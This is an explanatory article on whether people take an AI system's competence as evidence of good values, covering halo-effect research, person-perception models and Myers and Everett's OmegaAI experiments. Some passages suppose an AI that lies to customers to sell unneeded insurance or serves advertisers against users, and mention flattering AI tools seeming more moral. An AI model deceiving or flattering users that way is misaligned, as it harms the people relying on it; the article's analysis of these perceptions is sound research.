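# Do people take an AI system's competence as a sign that its values are good?

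## What it would mean to confuse capability with good values

People form opinions about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and about whether the systems have good values. These opinions need not go together, since an agent can be very good at reaching its goals whatever those goals are. Psychologists have begun to study whether people who think highly of a system's ability also come to think highly of its values, even when they have learned nothing new about those values. They draw on older research into how people judge one another, and on a debate among philosophers and AI safety researchers over whether to expect more intelligent agents to behave better.

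Suppose a programmer has spent two days trying to work out why her program crashes about once in every thousand runs. She pastes the code into a chatbot, which finds the bug within a minute. She makes the change it suggests, and the crashes stop. Later that day she asks the same chatbot whether to report a colleague who has been claiming dinners with friends as business expenses. The chatbot advises her to speak to him privately first and go to their manager only if he continues. She thinks this advice is wise and follows it.

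### Five things in one exchange

The programmer has judged the chatbot competent, and she has good grounds for it, though what she has seen is skill with code.

She may also have come to believe that the chatbot is fair-minded, or that it cares what happens to her colleague. To believe either is to attribute good values to the chatbot, and the repaired program gives no direct support for such a belief about its character. Some philosophers would object that a chatbot has no character to be right or wrong about. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, report a similar argument that trust in AI is "conceptual nonsense" because genuine trust needs a partner capable of good will. They answer that people may still treat AI systems as social agents. The same answer applies to values, because a user can believe that a chatbot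 has good values even if it has no values at all.

Endorsement is her agreement with the verdict itself. She could agree without having any view of the chatbot's character. Perhaps she already thought that one should talk to a colleague before reporting him, and would have agreed with the same sentence in a newspaper column. But endorsing a verdict can easily lead to thinking well of whoever gave it. The psychologists Bauman and Helzer note that people infer a person's character traits from that person's moral judgements. A chatbot could therefore gain a reputation for good character because people agree with its verdicts, without its competence playing any part.

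Trust is a separate concept, which psychologists mostly understand as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Everett and colleagues distinguish performance trust, which is confidence that a system works reliably, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is ethical and sincere. The programmer gained some performance trust when she saw the crashes stop, but asking about her colleague also requires some moral trust.

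Finally, she acts on the advice. People's actions are a poor guide to their attitudes towards AI systems. Everett and colleagues point out that people sometimes report trusting a system that they then do not use, and sometimes call a system untrustworthy but still change their judgements after hearing its advice. The programmer may have acted because the chatbot's reasons persuaded her, or she may have deferred, adopting the view because of who or what gave it. She could defer without any opinion about the chatbot's values, just by thinking that it is clever and so probably right about this too.

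### Competence, power and two parts of morality

Competence, which researchers also call intelligence or capability, is how able an agent is to achieve goals. How it is defined can affect what people infer from it. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, by Myers and Everett, is the research closest to the present question. Some of its studies used a broad definition that covered reasoning, understanding the world, acquiring knowledge and solving problems. Others asked participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve whatever goal it was working towards. Someone who reads the broad definition may well suppose that understanding the world includes understanding people and what hurts them, while the narrow definition gives much less reason to suppose this.

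Power is how much an agent can bring about or prevent in the world, even when others resist. Its sources include competence, money, legal authority and access to machinery. A chatbot that can only print text has little power, however good it is at finding faults in code. If it were given control of a company's servers, it would have more power without being any more competent. In *Vertical and horizontal inequality are status and power differences*, Fiske and Bai define power more narrowly, as control of resources, and distinguish it from status, which is respect and prestige. They add that people assume those with high status are competent. If the same holds for machines, a system's fame could raise people's opinion of its ability before anyone has tried it.

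"Morality" also covers two things, which Myers and Everett call moral competence and moral motivation. They measure perceived moral competence by asking how much an agent knows about moral norms, how well it can predict when its actions will have good or bad outcomes, and how well it can explain why an action was right or wrong. For moral motivation, they ask how concerned the agent is with avoiding harm, how motivated it is to help others, and how fair it is. An agent can have a lot of moral competence and very little moral motivation. Their example is highly intelligent psychopaths, who may accurately predict and report other people's moral judgements without feeling any commitment to them.

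It is reasonable to expect a more capable system to know more about moral norms, just as one expects it to know more about tax law. Expecting it to care more about the people those norms protect is a much stronger claim, and that is the claim "good values" implies. Someone who calls a more capable machine "more moral" might mean either, and researchers can't tell which from a single question about morality.

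Other writers define moral competence more strictly. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines it as the capacity to produce morally acceptable outputs for morally appropriate reasons, and calls merely producing acceptable outputs "moral performance". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an unresolved dispute over whether the term "moral competence" suits language models at all. Under the stricter definition, the sensible reply about the expenses is moral performance, and one such reply doesn't establish that the system has moral competence.

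Moral motivation can also be defined by behaviour. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) defines it, for a language model, as consistency between the model's stated principles and its outputs, including under hostile prompts, in role-play and under pressure to produce harmful content. This definition is useful because someone could test for that consistency without first settling whether a machine can care about anything. After one calm conversation, the programmer has not seen the model tested in this way.

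### How people size up others

Research on person perception gives a reason to think that judgements of ability and intention should stay separate. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition* (2007), Fiske, Cuddy and Glick summarised decades of this research using two dimensions, warmth and competence. Someone who meets a stranger needs to know whether the stranger intends good or ill, and whether the stranger can act on that intention. Warmth covers perceived intention, including friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality. Competence covers perceived ability, including intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy. Fiske and colleagues argue that people judge warmth sooner and give it more weight because a stranger's abilities matter less if the stranger means no harm.

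Nothing in this account implies that ability is evidence of good intentions. If anything, ability makes intentions matter more, since Fiske and colleagues remark that an enemy's competence may have greater consequences than a friend's. Someone who learned that an AI system was more capable than she had thought would then have more reason to ask what it was likely to do, but the discovery would not help her answer the question.

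Yet when people judge individuals, their ratings of warmth and competence correlate positively, though modestly. Fiske and colleagues attribute this to the halo effect, in which a general impression or one salient trait influences ratings of other traits. When people judge social groups, the correlation is often negative. They tend to see the rich, for example, as capable and cold. It is not obvious which pattern judgments of AI should follow. A single chatbot with a name and a manner of speaking resembles an individual, whereas "AI" as a topic in the news may be closer to a group.

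Goodwin (2015) argues that the older notion of warmth runs friendliness and moral character together. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein was highly principled but notoriously severe with his students, while L. Ron Hubbard, who founded Scientology, was charming but, in Goodwin's view, of doubtful character. On this newer view, moral character shows whether a person's intentions are good, competence shows how effectively the person will carry them out, and friendliness shows how well the person will recruit allies. The distinction matters for research on machines because people might rate a cheerful chatbot highly on a questionnaire about warmth even if they had no opinion about its honesty.

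Researchers have not fully settled how far ordinary people distinguish friendliness from morality. In *Navigating the Social World* (2021), Abele, Ellemers and colleagues brought the proponents of five competing models to an agreement. They kept two broad dimensions, splitting one into ability and assertiveness and the other into friendliness and morality. *Ability, assertiveness, morality, and friendliness?* (2025) tested this scheme in seven studies with 4,577 participants, using trait words from the rival models. Cluster analysis, which sorts items by similarity, clearly separated all four facets. But a statistical model with four facets fitted the ratings no better than one with two dimensions. So people can tell a friendly person from a principled one, though their ratings of the two qualities may still be hard to separate.

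When asked directly, people say intelligence is not much of a guide to a person's morality. In *Moral character information predominates in person perception and evaluation* (Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin, 2014), raters scored how useful various traits would be for judging someone's moral character, on a scale from 1 to 9. Traits such as honesty, fairness and loyalty averaged 7.64, while abilities such as intelligence, logic and creativity averaged 3.94. If people nonetheless think better of a machine's values when they learn that it is clever, they are relying on a trait that many of them would consider a poor guide to moral character.

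### What would count as evidence

Merging happens when people think better of an AI system's values because they think it is more capable, without new evidence about those values. To detect it, a researcher needs to vary the system's competence, hold the information about its values fixed, and see whether judgements of the values change. In the simplest version, the researcher randomly assigns each participant one of two descriptions, which are identical except that one system is very capable and the other is not. If participants who read about the very capable system rate its values more highly, that is evidence of merging.

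Holding the information fixed is difficult. Myers and Everett acknowledge a flaw of this kind in an early pilot study, where they conveyed an AI's intelligence by describing a breakthrough in vaccine research. Readers learned both that the system was clever and that it had done some good.

A description can also change beliefs about things it doesn't mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give the example of a survey about a fictional country. Respondents who are told that the country is a democracy are more likely to picture it in Europe, so any difference in their answers may be due to the imagined location. Two versions of a text are "information equivalent" if every respondent would hold the same background beliefs after reading either one. In the AI case, readers of the "very capable" description may assume that a rich company built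 the system, or that more people tested it before release, and may think better of its values for that reason.

Applying this to merging is complicated because Dafoe and colleagues treat the spread of belief from one attribute to another as a nuisance. A researcher who studies merging wants to observe one such spread, from competence to values, and prevent the others. Dafoe and colleagues found that asking people to consider a scenario in the abstract does not help. Stating background details helps, but only with those details and others closely tied to them. A researcher might specify, for instance, that both systems come from the same company and went through the same safety training. A third remedy is to build a story in which chance or accident determines the attribute of interest. An augmentation design works similarly, in that people rate an agent, read that one of its traits has sharply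 increased, and rate it again. The system's maker and history stay the same, but participants can see what has changed and may guess what the researcher is after.

Finding that people take competence as a sign of good values would not by itself show that they are making a mistake. In one model that Dafoe and colleagues consider, respondents who are told about an attribute update their beliefs about whatever usually accompanies it in the real world. If capable systems usually do have better values, inferring values from capability may be a sound rule of thumb. Whether it is sound depends partly on how companies train their systems and partly on whether the orthogonality thesis is true. This thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

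### Why a correlation is not enough

It would be much cheaper to survey people about how capable and how ethical they find the chatbots they use, and check whether the two ratings are correlated. But they could be correlated for at least three reasons other than people confusing capability with good values.

An AI system may really have both competence and good values. If the companies with the most capable systems also put the most work into making them behave well, an accurate observer will rate those systems highly on both. Researchers who study employee ratings face the same problem. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, use "true halo" for the actual correlation between people's qualities and "halo rater error" for the effect of a rater's general impression on specific ratings. Both contribute to the observed correlation between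 ratings. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed a moratorium on using measures of halo as outcomes in applied research because the two are so hard to separate.

The influence may also run the other way, so that people who approve of a system's values think it more competent. Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, found that people readily use information about someone's morality to judge that person's competence, even though they believe the two are independent. A user who liked a chatbot's answer about the expenses might likewise rate the chatbot higher as a programmer.

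Or a third factor may raise both ratings. Flattery is a plausible candidate. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint suggesting that people see AI tools that tell users what they want to hear as both more intelligent and more moral. Enthusiasm for technology in general could have the same effect, since an enthusiast may rate every system highly on everything.

Randomly assigning people to read about a fictional system deals with all three. When chance decides who reads about the capable system, the two groups do not differ on average in their enthusiasm or in their prior approval of AI. Because the system is fictional, it has no real virtues for the sharper observers to detect. The remaining difference between the groups is the description they read, so its wording matters a great deal.

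### What depends on the answer

A user like the programmer can check a code repair more easily than advice about a colleague. If the repair had been wrong, the program would have kept crashing, but she might never find out that the advice was bad. If the chatbot's competence at fixing code makes her less inclined to question its values when it gives advice, she will be less careful where she is least likely to catch an error.

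Myers and Everett worry that politicians may call for deregulation on the unstated assumption that more powerful systems will automatically do more good, and that scrutiny will weaken when advanced systems pose the greatest risks. Everett and colleagues want regulators to make the limits of AI systems known, so that people trust a system only as much as it deserves. A page from the University of Alabama at Birmingham describes a *Nature* paper by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, who argue that existing tests don't prove AI models are morally competent. According to the page, such proof should come before AI is used for decisions such as allocating organs among patients. A hospital board that took a model's skill at diagnosis as a sign of its fairness would see little need to ask for that proof.

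## How a judgement of one trait spreads to another

The halo effect got its name from a short paper about airmen. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings*, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike (1920) looked at the marks that army officers had given other men for intelligence, physique, leadership and character. One officer had marked 137 aviation cadets. His marks for intelligence correlated at 0.51 with his marks for physique, at 0.58 with those for leadership and at 0.64 with those for character. (Two sets of marks that rise and fall exactly together correlate at 1, and unrelated sets correlate at 0.)

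Thorndike thought these figures were too high to be accurate. Clever cadets may have been somewhat fitter than dull ones, but hardly to that extent. Marks from the next three officers he studied had the same fault, with physique correlating on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. He called the correlations "too high and too even", because if the officers had judged each quality separately, some pairs of qualities should have correlated closely and others hardly at all. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early manual on selecting staff, gives an average correlation of 0.67 between aviation officers' marks for general ability and their marks for flying, even though Thorndike regarded flying as a highly specialised skill.

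The 0.64 correlation between intelligence and character is the most relevant to whether people take ability as a sign of good values, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The army's scale listed loyalty and freedom from selfishness under personal qualities, alongside industry, dependability and readiness to cooperate. An officer might reasonably infer some of these from good work. Thorndike also had no independent measure of the cadets' actual intelligence or character, so he had to rely on his sense of what was plausible.

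### A simple model of halo

Some arithmetic makes the difficulty easier to see. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the real trait, the rater's general impression of the person, and random error:

competence rating = real competence + general impression + error

morality rating = real morality + general impression + error

The general impression is the same in both lines, while each rating has its own error.

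Suppose, using invented numbers, that real competence and real morality each have a variance of 1, where variance measures how much a quantity differs from one person to the next. Suppose also that the general impression and each error have a variance of 0.5, and that all of these vary independently. Each rating then has a variance of 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The two ratings share only the general impression, so their covariance, which measures how far they vary together, is 0.5. Because both ratings have the same variance, their correlation is the covariance divided by that variance, or 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The ratings of competence and morality are therefore positively correlated, even though the real traits are unrelated in this example.

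A rater with no halo could produce the same correlation of 0.25. This happens if the general impression is removed, the variance of each error is raised to 1, and the real traits correlate at 0.5. Each rating still has a variance of 2 and the covariance is still 0.5, so the correlation is again 0.25. Someone who saw only the ratings could not tell these two raters apart.

The model also gives a reason to doubt that halo alone produced Thorndike's correlation of 0.64. If the cadets' real intelligence and character were unrelated, and the error variance stayed at 0.5, the general impression would need a variance of about 2.7 to produce that correlation, so it would differ far more from cadet to cadet than the real traits did. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the two qualities overlapped somewhat, either in the cadets or in the wording of the scale.

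A halo could lead to merging because, in the model, anything that improves the general impression raises every favourable rating by the same amount. If a display of skill improves the general impression by 0.3, the morality rating also rises by 0.3, even though the rater has learned nothing about morality.

### One instructor, two impressions

In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested whether a general impression changes other judgements. They filmed two interviews with the same man, a Belgian college instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong accent. In one interview he was warm, and said he encouraged discussion in class and found it stimulating. In the other he was cold, and said he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he couldn't trust students to do the reading.

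Each of the 118 participants, all students at the University of Michigan, watched one of the two versions, which lasted about seven minutes. On an eight-point scale, students who saw the warm version rated their liking for the instructor at 5.48 on average, compared with 3.18 for those who saw the cold version. Most of the warm group found his physical appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. About half of the warm group found his accent appealing, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

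The instructor might have smiled more in the warm interview, which would have given the students a real reason to prefer his looks. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed the tapes without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. This test could not rule out a difference in his accent.

The students did not notice that how much they liked the instructor had affected their other ratings of him. Nisbett and Wilson asked 34 of the original participants whether it had, and most said no. They asked another 56 whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that these things had made them like him less, when roughly the reverse had happened and their dislike of him had lowered their ratings of these things. Nisbett and Wilson concede that these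 students could have been partly right if the man's looks and accent really were unattractive. But in that case, the students who saw the warm version were wrong to think that the same features had not put them off.

So asking people whether an AI system's ability has influenced their view of its values is unlikely to show whether it has. Goodwin, Piazza and Rozin's participants thought intelligence a poor guide to moral character. They may have been sincere, but people can believe this and still let a display of intelligence influence them.

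Nisbett and Wilson also distinguish a weak form of the halo effect from a strong one. In the weak form, people who know little about a trait judge it from their general impression. In the strong form, the general impression changes their judgement of something they can see or hear, such as the instructor's accent. The weak form would be enough to make most users of AI merge their judgements of a system's competence and its values. The programmer whose chatbot found the bug, for example, had almost no evidence about its values that could contradict a good general impression.

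In *An Analysis of the Generalizability and Stability of the Halo Effect*, Gabrieli, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed 380 people photographs of 64 strangers' faces and asked how much they liked and trusted each one. The two ratings correlated at 0.676, although a photograph contains next to no evidence of whether someone deserves trust. They did not experimentally vary how likeable a face was, so trust may have influenced liking rather than the reverse.

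None of these studies tests whether judging someone competent leads people to judge them moral. Thorndike had ratings of both traits, but could show only that they were correlated. Nisbett and Wilson ran an experiment, but it tested whether students who saw a friendly instructor, and so liked him more, rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent differently from students who saw him act unfriendly.

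### Morality has more pull than competence

If competence affects moral judgement through a general impression, the size of the effect depends largely on how much competence improves that impression. It seems to improve it less than morality does. Fiske and colleagues report a study of 200 trait words in which warmth, in the older sense that includes morality, had a weight of 0.58 in people's overall evaluations, and competence 0.42. Lee (2021) describes an experiment in which participants read descriptions of a person's behaviour and rated their overall impression after each one. The descriptions were equally favourable or unfavourable, but those about morality shifted the impression more than those about sociability or competence.

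One would therefore expect a stronger halo effect from morality to competence than the reverse, and there is good evidence that morality does affect judgements of competence. Across six studies with 1,567 participants, Stellar and Willer found that people judged someone less competent when they had information that the person was immoral. In two of the studies, the transgression was hypothetical. In others, the person had cheated on a laboratory task, acted selfishly in an economic game, or received low morality ratings from coworkers.

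According to Myers and Everett, the immoral people lost most in judgements of their social competence. Someone who cheats or behaves selfishly may seem bad at understanding other people or predicting how they will react. People could draw that conclusion about one particular ability without any general dislike of the person, which suggests that more than a reversed halo effect was involved.

Myers and Everett suggest that social intelligence may also link general competence to morality. If so, the kind of ability an AI system displays should affect how moral people think it is. A chatbot that notices a user is upset and responds tactfully might gain a better moral reputation than one that finds a rare bug, even if both feats are equally impressive. Under the simple halo model, the two feats would improve moral reputation equally, so an experiment comparing them could help to tell the two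 explanations apart.

### When the more competent one seems colder

The halo effect makes favourable judgements go together, but when people compare two groups or individuals, they often judge the one that seems better on one dimension to be worse on another. Psychologists call this the compensation effect. In *Fundamental dimensions of social judgment*, Judd, James-Hawkins and colleagues (2005) had participants judge pairs of groups or individuals from descriptions of their behaviour. In one experiment, the descriptions made one of two invented groups look more competent but left the warmth of both ambiguous. Participants judged the more competent group to be the colder of the two.

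The effect also works with unfavourable information. Kervyn, Judd and Yzerbyt found in *You want to appear competent?* that unfavourable information about a group's sociability can make the group seem more competent, and vice versa.

This appears to contradict Stellar and Willer's finding that participants judged immoral people to be less competent. One difference is that the compensation experiments showed participants two targets together. People judging one person may extend a good or bad impression to other traits, while people judging a pair may look for how the two differ. The studies also varied different traits. "Mean" and "cold" can describe someone who is unfriendly but honest, while Stellar and Willer's targets cheated or acted selfishly. People may think a brusque surgeon is more skilled than a charming one, but they probably wouldn't think that of a surgeon who falsifies records.

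For the same reason, compensation is not direct evidence about how people judge an AI system's values. Someone who calls the more capable of two systems "cold" may still expect it to tell the truth.

### When ability makes a bad person worse

A third complication is that competence may not count as a favourable trait. Fiske and colleagues describe a 1946 study in which the psychologist Solomon Asch gave students lists of adjectives and asked what sort of person each list brought to mind. Intelligence came across as wisdom when the list also included "warm", but as slyness when it included "cold".

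Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016), in *When it's bad to be friendly and smart*, argue that competence is attractive in a good person but can make an immoral person look worse. This fits Goodwin's view that competence shows how effectively people will carry out their intentions. For example, a skilled burglar does more harm than a clumsy one.

People can consider the skilled burglar worse than the clumsy one without believing that he is greedier or more callous. They may have the same opinion of both men's motives and still prefer to live near the clumsy one. So Landy and colleagues describe a change in how people evaluate the whole person, whereas merging is a change in what they believe about someone's values. Both could happen together if a person's skill slightly improved people's opinion of his motives while making them much more afraid of him.

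### A capable AI whose values are unknown

Suppose someone reads about an AI system that solves hard problems in engineering and law, but learns nothing about its values. If there is a halo effect, she will think somewhat better of its values than if she had read about a mediocre system. The effect should be modest, since competence contributes less than morality to general impressions. It should also extend to traits unrelated to morality, such as how pleasant she expects the system to be. A halo effect alone would make the system seem safer too, but Myers and Everett found that people judged more intelligent AI to be more dangerous.

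People weigh evidence of competence and friendliness differently, which could help such a halo last. Fiske and colleagues point out that people readily attribute competent behaviour to real ability, and that a few later failures do not undo a reputation for competence. Friendly behaviour counts for less, because even bad people can be nice when it suits them. If the same holds for machines, one spectacular success could convince people of a system's ability, while months of polite answers would leave them unsure of its values. They might then judge those values by their general impression of the system.

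The result could change if the reader saw two systems together. Companies often announce a new model by comparing it with an older one or with a rival's, and compensation appears in this kind of setting. Participants in an experiment might then rate the more capable model as colder than the other, and as colder than if they had seen it alone. An augmentation design also invites a comparison, but between an agent and an earlier version of the same agent. Judd and colleagues compared different targets, so it isn't clear that their result carries over.

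We cannot infer from Landy and colleagues' work which values the reader will attribute to the system. Her reaction to its ability would depend on what she already assumes. Greater ability will make it more attractive to her if she believes that companies build AI to be helpful, but more alarming if she suspects that the system serves advertisers at her expense.

### A capable AI whose values are known to be bad

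Now suppose she learns that the system has been lying to customers to sell them insurance they don't need. She no longer has to guess whether it is honest, so its ability could improve her view of its honesty only through the strong form of halo, in which an impression changes how people judge something they can observe directly. Nisbett and Wilson found such an effect on judgements of an accent, but judging a documented lie depends much less on taste. According to Fiske and colleagues, people also give unkind behaviour a lot of weight because they attribute it to character rather than circumstances.

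A user's moral judgement of an AI system probably influences her estimate of its ability more than the reverse. If people judge machines as Stellar and Willer's participants judged other people, she will think a dishonest system less competent than an honest one with the same skills, particularly at dealing with people. This could be a serious mistake, because a system that has deceived many customers may be very good at predicting what they will believe.

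If she compared the system directly with a friendlier rival, she might make the opposite mistake. Compensation could lead her to overestimate the less friendly system's ability, though Kervyn and colleagues studied human groups, and an outright lie is more serious than a lack of warmth. Neither mistake would lead her to think that the system's values are good.

Landy and colleagues' work implies that someone who thinks an AI system is dishonest would dislike it more if she also believed it was capable. Ability can also bring power and status, which separately affect moral judgement. If a researcher asked her only for an overall rating of the system, her rating would fall as its ability rose. The researcher might conclude that she thought its values had become worse, when she may only have realised how many people it could deceive.

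## Experiments that describe an AI as more intelligent

In June 2026, Myers and Everett published four pilot studies and five main studies in the journal *Experimental Philosophy*. In all nine, people expected a more intelligent AI to be more moral. In the six studies that used a single rating of morality, the increase ranged from 0.24 to 1.11 points on a seven-point scale. They asked about an AI system's morality, trustworthiness and danger in separate questions, so readers can distinguish a lower opinion of its values from a greater fear of what it could do.

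The paper reports 3,895 participants, though the figures for the separate studies add up to 3,913. All lived in the United Kingdom and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research questionnaires. *Experimental Studies on Perceptions of AI Intelligence and Morality, 2022-2025* (Everett, 2026) dates the data collection to 2023, so participants who read about "current" AI would have thought of early versions of ChatGPT.

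Myers and Everett say they pre-registered all nine studies, meaning that they put their predictions and planned analyses on record before collecting the data. In their supplement, however, they exclude Study 1a from the pre-registered studies in one place and link to its pre-registration in another.

### Tom and OmegaAI

Most of the studies concern a fictional system called OmegaAI, and the five main studies also involve a man called Tom. Study 1a compared four groups of participants, each of which read a different description. One group read that experts had tested OmegaAI and rated it "extremely high in intelligence", another read that the experts had rated it very low, and the other two read the same things about Tom. Myers and Everett asked all the participants to suppose that the experts were right, and then to say what they expected OmegaAI or Tom to be like "given" that high or low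 intelligence.

That instruction encourages people to infer an AI's other traits from its intelligence, and participants had no other information to use. Someone who reads about a new AI model in the news might never consider what its intelligence implies about its morality.

In Study 1b, which used the augmentation design, the agent started with very low intelligence. A breakthrough in machine learning made OmegaAI more intelligent, and a pill took Tom "from having very low intelligence to being intelligent at a super-human level". In both studies, other participants read about an agent's morality instead, so that Myers and Everett could also test whether morality affected judgements of intelligence.

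Participants rated the agent's intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and danger with one question each, such as "How moral do you think OmegaAI is?", on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very much"). In a second set of questions, they compared the agent with an average person on a scale from −3 (much less) to 3 (much more), where 0 meant equal.

Myers and Everett also report Cohen's d, an effect size that divides the difference between two averages by how much people's answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In the augmentation studies, they divide instead by how much the reported change varied from person to person, so values of d from the two designs are not strictly comparable.

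### The pilot studies

Pilot A was about the future of AI in general. Some of its 331 participants read that experts expected AI to become "far more intelligent than even the most intelligent human". The rest read that AI would not match human intelligence in the near future, and that chatbots were "just repeating words back to us". Both groups rated how far AI would support the values that humans agree are important. The average rating was 3.20 in the first group and 2.57 in the second (d = 0.48).

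In Pilot B, the vaccine study (374 participants), the more intelligent version of OmegaAI proposed a promising vaccine within minutes, while the other version produced biological nonsense and named proteins that do not exist. Participants rated the more intelligent version's morality at 3.65 and the other's at 2.72 (d = 0.63). The study was flawed because the more intelligent version had also done some good.

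The last two pilots used the augmentation design and started from AI much like the systems people already knew. In Pilot C, 362 people first rated an OmegaAI comparable to ChatGPT. About half then read that a breakthrough had made it "super intelligent", and their average rating of its morality rose from 3.22 to 3.46, a small effect (d = 0.22).

Pilot D, with 332 participants, described OmegaAI as a first attempt at an autonomous agent, no better than existing models and sometimes worse. After OmegaAI became superintelligent in the scenario, its morality rating rose from 2.68 to 3.12 (d = 0.38). The initial system was less like current AI than its description suggests, since participants rated its general intelligence at only 2.93, whereas those in Pilot C gave their system 4.92 on a slightly different question.

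### A dull man and a brilliant machine

Among the 695 people in Study 1a, those who read about a highly intelligent OmegaAI rated its morality at 3.49, and those who read about an unintelligent one rated it at 2.55 (d = 0.76). People also rated Tom as more moral when he was described as intelligent (4.85) than when he was described as unintelligent (4.25; d = 0.64). The size of the increase did not differ reliably between OmegaAI and Tom.

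In Study 1b, which had 739 participants, OmegaAI's morality rating rose by 1.11 points when it became superintelligent, from 2.43 to 3.54. Tom's rose by only 0.23, from 3.99 to 4.22.

Myers and Everett suggest that people think of human morality as natural and intuitive, so Tom does not need to be clever to be good, whereas a machine would need intelligence to compute what is right. Different starting ratings may also have contributed to the difference in effect. Participants thought an unintelligent Tom nearly as moral as the average person, so they had little reason to think better of a clever Tom. OmegaAI's rating started near the bottom of the scale and had more room to rise.

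Participants rated OmegaAI as more moral when it was more intelligent, but still as less moral than the average person. In Study 1b, they rated it 0.54 points below the average person after its breakthrough. They also rated the highly intelligent AI below the average person in Study 1a and all four pilots. In Study 1a, they rated an unintelligent Tom as more moral than a highly intelligent OmegaAI.

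These studies also leave open whether participants expected the cleverer machine to care more about doing right or only to know more about it.

### Caring as well as knowing

In Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett therefore replaced the single question about morality with three about moral competence and three about moral motivation. They also switched to the narrow definition of intelligence, which covers only the ability to achieve goals.

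As expected, participants rated OmegaAI much higher on moral competence when it was described as more intelligent, but they also rated it higher on moral motivation. In Study 2a, a between-subjects study with 353 participants, the unintelligent OmegaAI received 2.08 for moral competence and the highly intelligent one 4.01 (d = 1.55). For moral motivation, they received 2.77 and 4.03 (d = 0.89). In Study 2b, an augmentation study with 362 participants, moral competence ratings rose from 2.22 to 4.73 (d = 1.52) and moral motivation ratings from 2.76 to 4.51 (d = 1.07).

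Ratings of Tom's moral motivation rose by 0.86 points in Study 2a and 0.84 in Study 2b. The increase for OmegaAI was reliably larger than Tom's only in Study 2b. Studies 1a and 1b differed in the same way. Participants also thought somewhat better of OmegaAI than in the earlier studies. They rated the highly intelligent version's moral motivation as equal to the average person's in Study 2a and slightly higher in Study 2b.

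This is the paper's strongest evidence for merging. Participants read that a machine had become better at reaching its goals, but read nothing about what those goals were. They concluded that it cared more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair.

Two features of the method weaken the evidence somewhat. First, the new definition was added to the old stories, in which a breakthrough improves the agent's knowledge and problem-solving, so participants may still have used the everyday meaning of intelligence. Second, the question about fairness mentioned being "unbiased and impartial". Someone might expect a better machine to be less biased, as a better thermometer is, without thinking it cares about justice. Myers and Everett averaged this answer with those about avoiding harm and helping others, so the average for moral motivation may partly reflect expectations of accuracy.

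People may also have assumed that OmegaAI existed to help its users. If so, a machine that gets better at reaching its goals will be more helpful, and participants may not have distinguished this from being more motivated to help. Myers and Everett consider a related explanation, that people trust developers to have built the machine for ethical purposes. They find this hard to reconcile with the results for Tom, who has no developer, and with the augmentation studies, where only a breakthrough in intelligence changes the machine. The second objection is less convincing, because participants could have assumed from the start that OmegaAI was meant to help and expected a cleverer version to do it better.

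### Asking people outright

In Study 3, Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how they connect intelligence with morality, rather than inferring this from two ratings of the same agent. Participants read that OmegaAI or Tom had gone from very low intelligence to superintelligence, and said how this change had affected the agent's other qualities. They answered on sliders from −50 ("Drastically reduced") to 50 ("Drastically increased"), with 0 meaning no change.

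On average, participants expected OmegaAI's moral competence to increase by 19.5 points and its moral motivation by 14.2. For Tom, they expected increases of 19.2 and 11.8. The differences between OmegaAI and Tom were small enough to be due to chance, so the stronger effect for AI in Studies 1b and 2b did not recur when people gave their expectations directly.

On average, participants expected OmegaAI's moral motivation to increase by 14 points out of a possible 50, which is moderate, and its intelligence to increase by 43. Their answers about moral motivation varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 15.5. That is larger than the average, so a fair number of people must have expected little change or a reduction.

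Goodwin and colleagues' participants, by contrast, thought that intelligence was a poor guide to a person's moral character. The two findings are compatible, because someone can believe that intelligent people vary greatly in character and that a given person would become somewhat kinder if they became much more intelligent. Participants in Study 3 also answered a question about moral motivation immediately after reading about a dramatic change, and some may have moved the slider because they thought something ought to have changed.

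### Trust and danger

Trust usually rose when the AI was more intelligent, but fear did not follow a consistent pattern. If people thought a more intelligent AI was more moral, one might expect them to trust it more and fear it less. The table gives average ratings of the AI on the seven-point scale, first when it was less intelligent and then when it was more intelligent. For Study 3, it instead gives the expected change on the slider.

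| Study | Trustworthiness of the AI | Danger from the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | 3.26 to 3.80: rose | 4.05 to 5.08: rose |
| Pilot B | 3.10 to 4.63: rose | 4.39 to 4.07: fell slightly |
| Pilot C | 3.82 to 3.64: fell slightly | 4.06 to 4.89: rose |
| Pilot D | 2.96 to 3.37: rose | 3.92 to 4.81: rose |
| Study 1a | 2.70 to 4.29: rose | 4.38 to 4.39: no clear change |
| Study 1b | 2.49 to 4.29: rose | 4.49 to 4.51: no clear change |
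| Study 2a | 2.51 to 4.48: rose | 4.60 to 4.49: no clear change |
| Study 2b | 2.48 to 4.52: rose | 4.68 to 4.31: fell slightly |
| Study 3 | +18.1 | +12.8 |

Myers and Everett write that greater intelligence increased trust in all their studies, but in Pilot C it slightly reduced it. That exception matters because Pilot C began with a system people considered fairly intelligent. The largest gains, of about 1.5 to 2 points, came in the studies where the less intelligent AI had performed badly or scored very low on every test. People have good reason not to rely on a machine like that, whatever they think of its values. Participants were asked only how "trustworthy" the AI would be, so their answers could reflect performance trust, moral trust or both.

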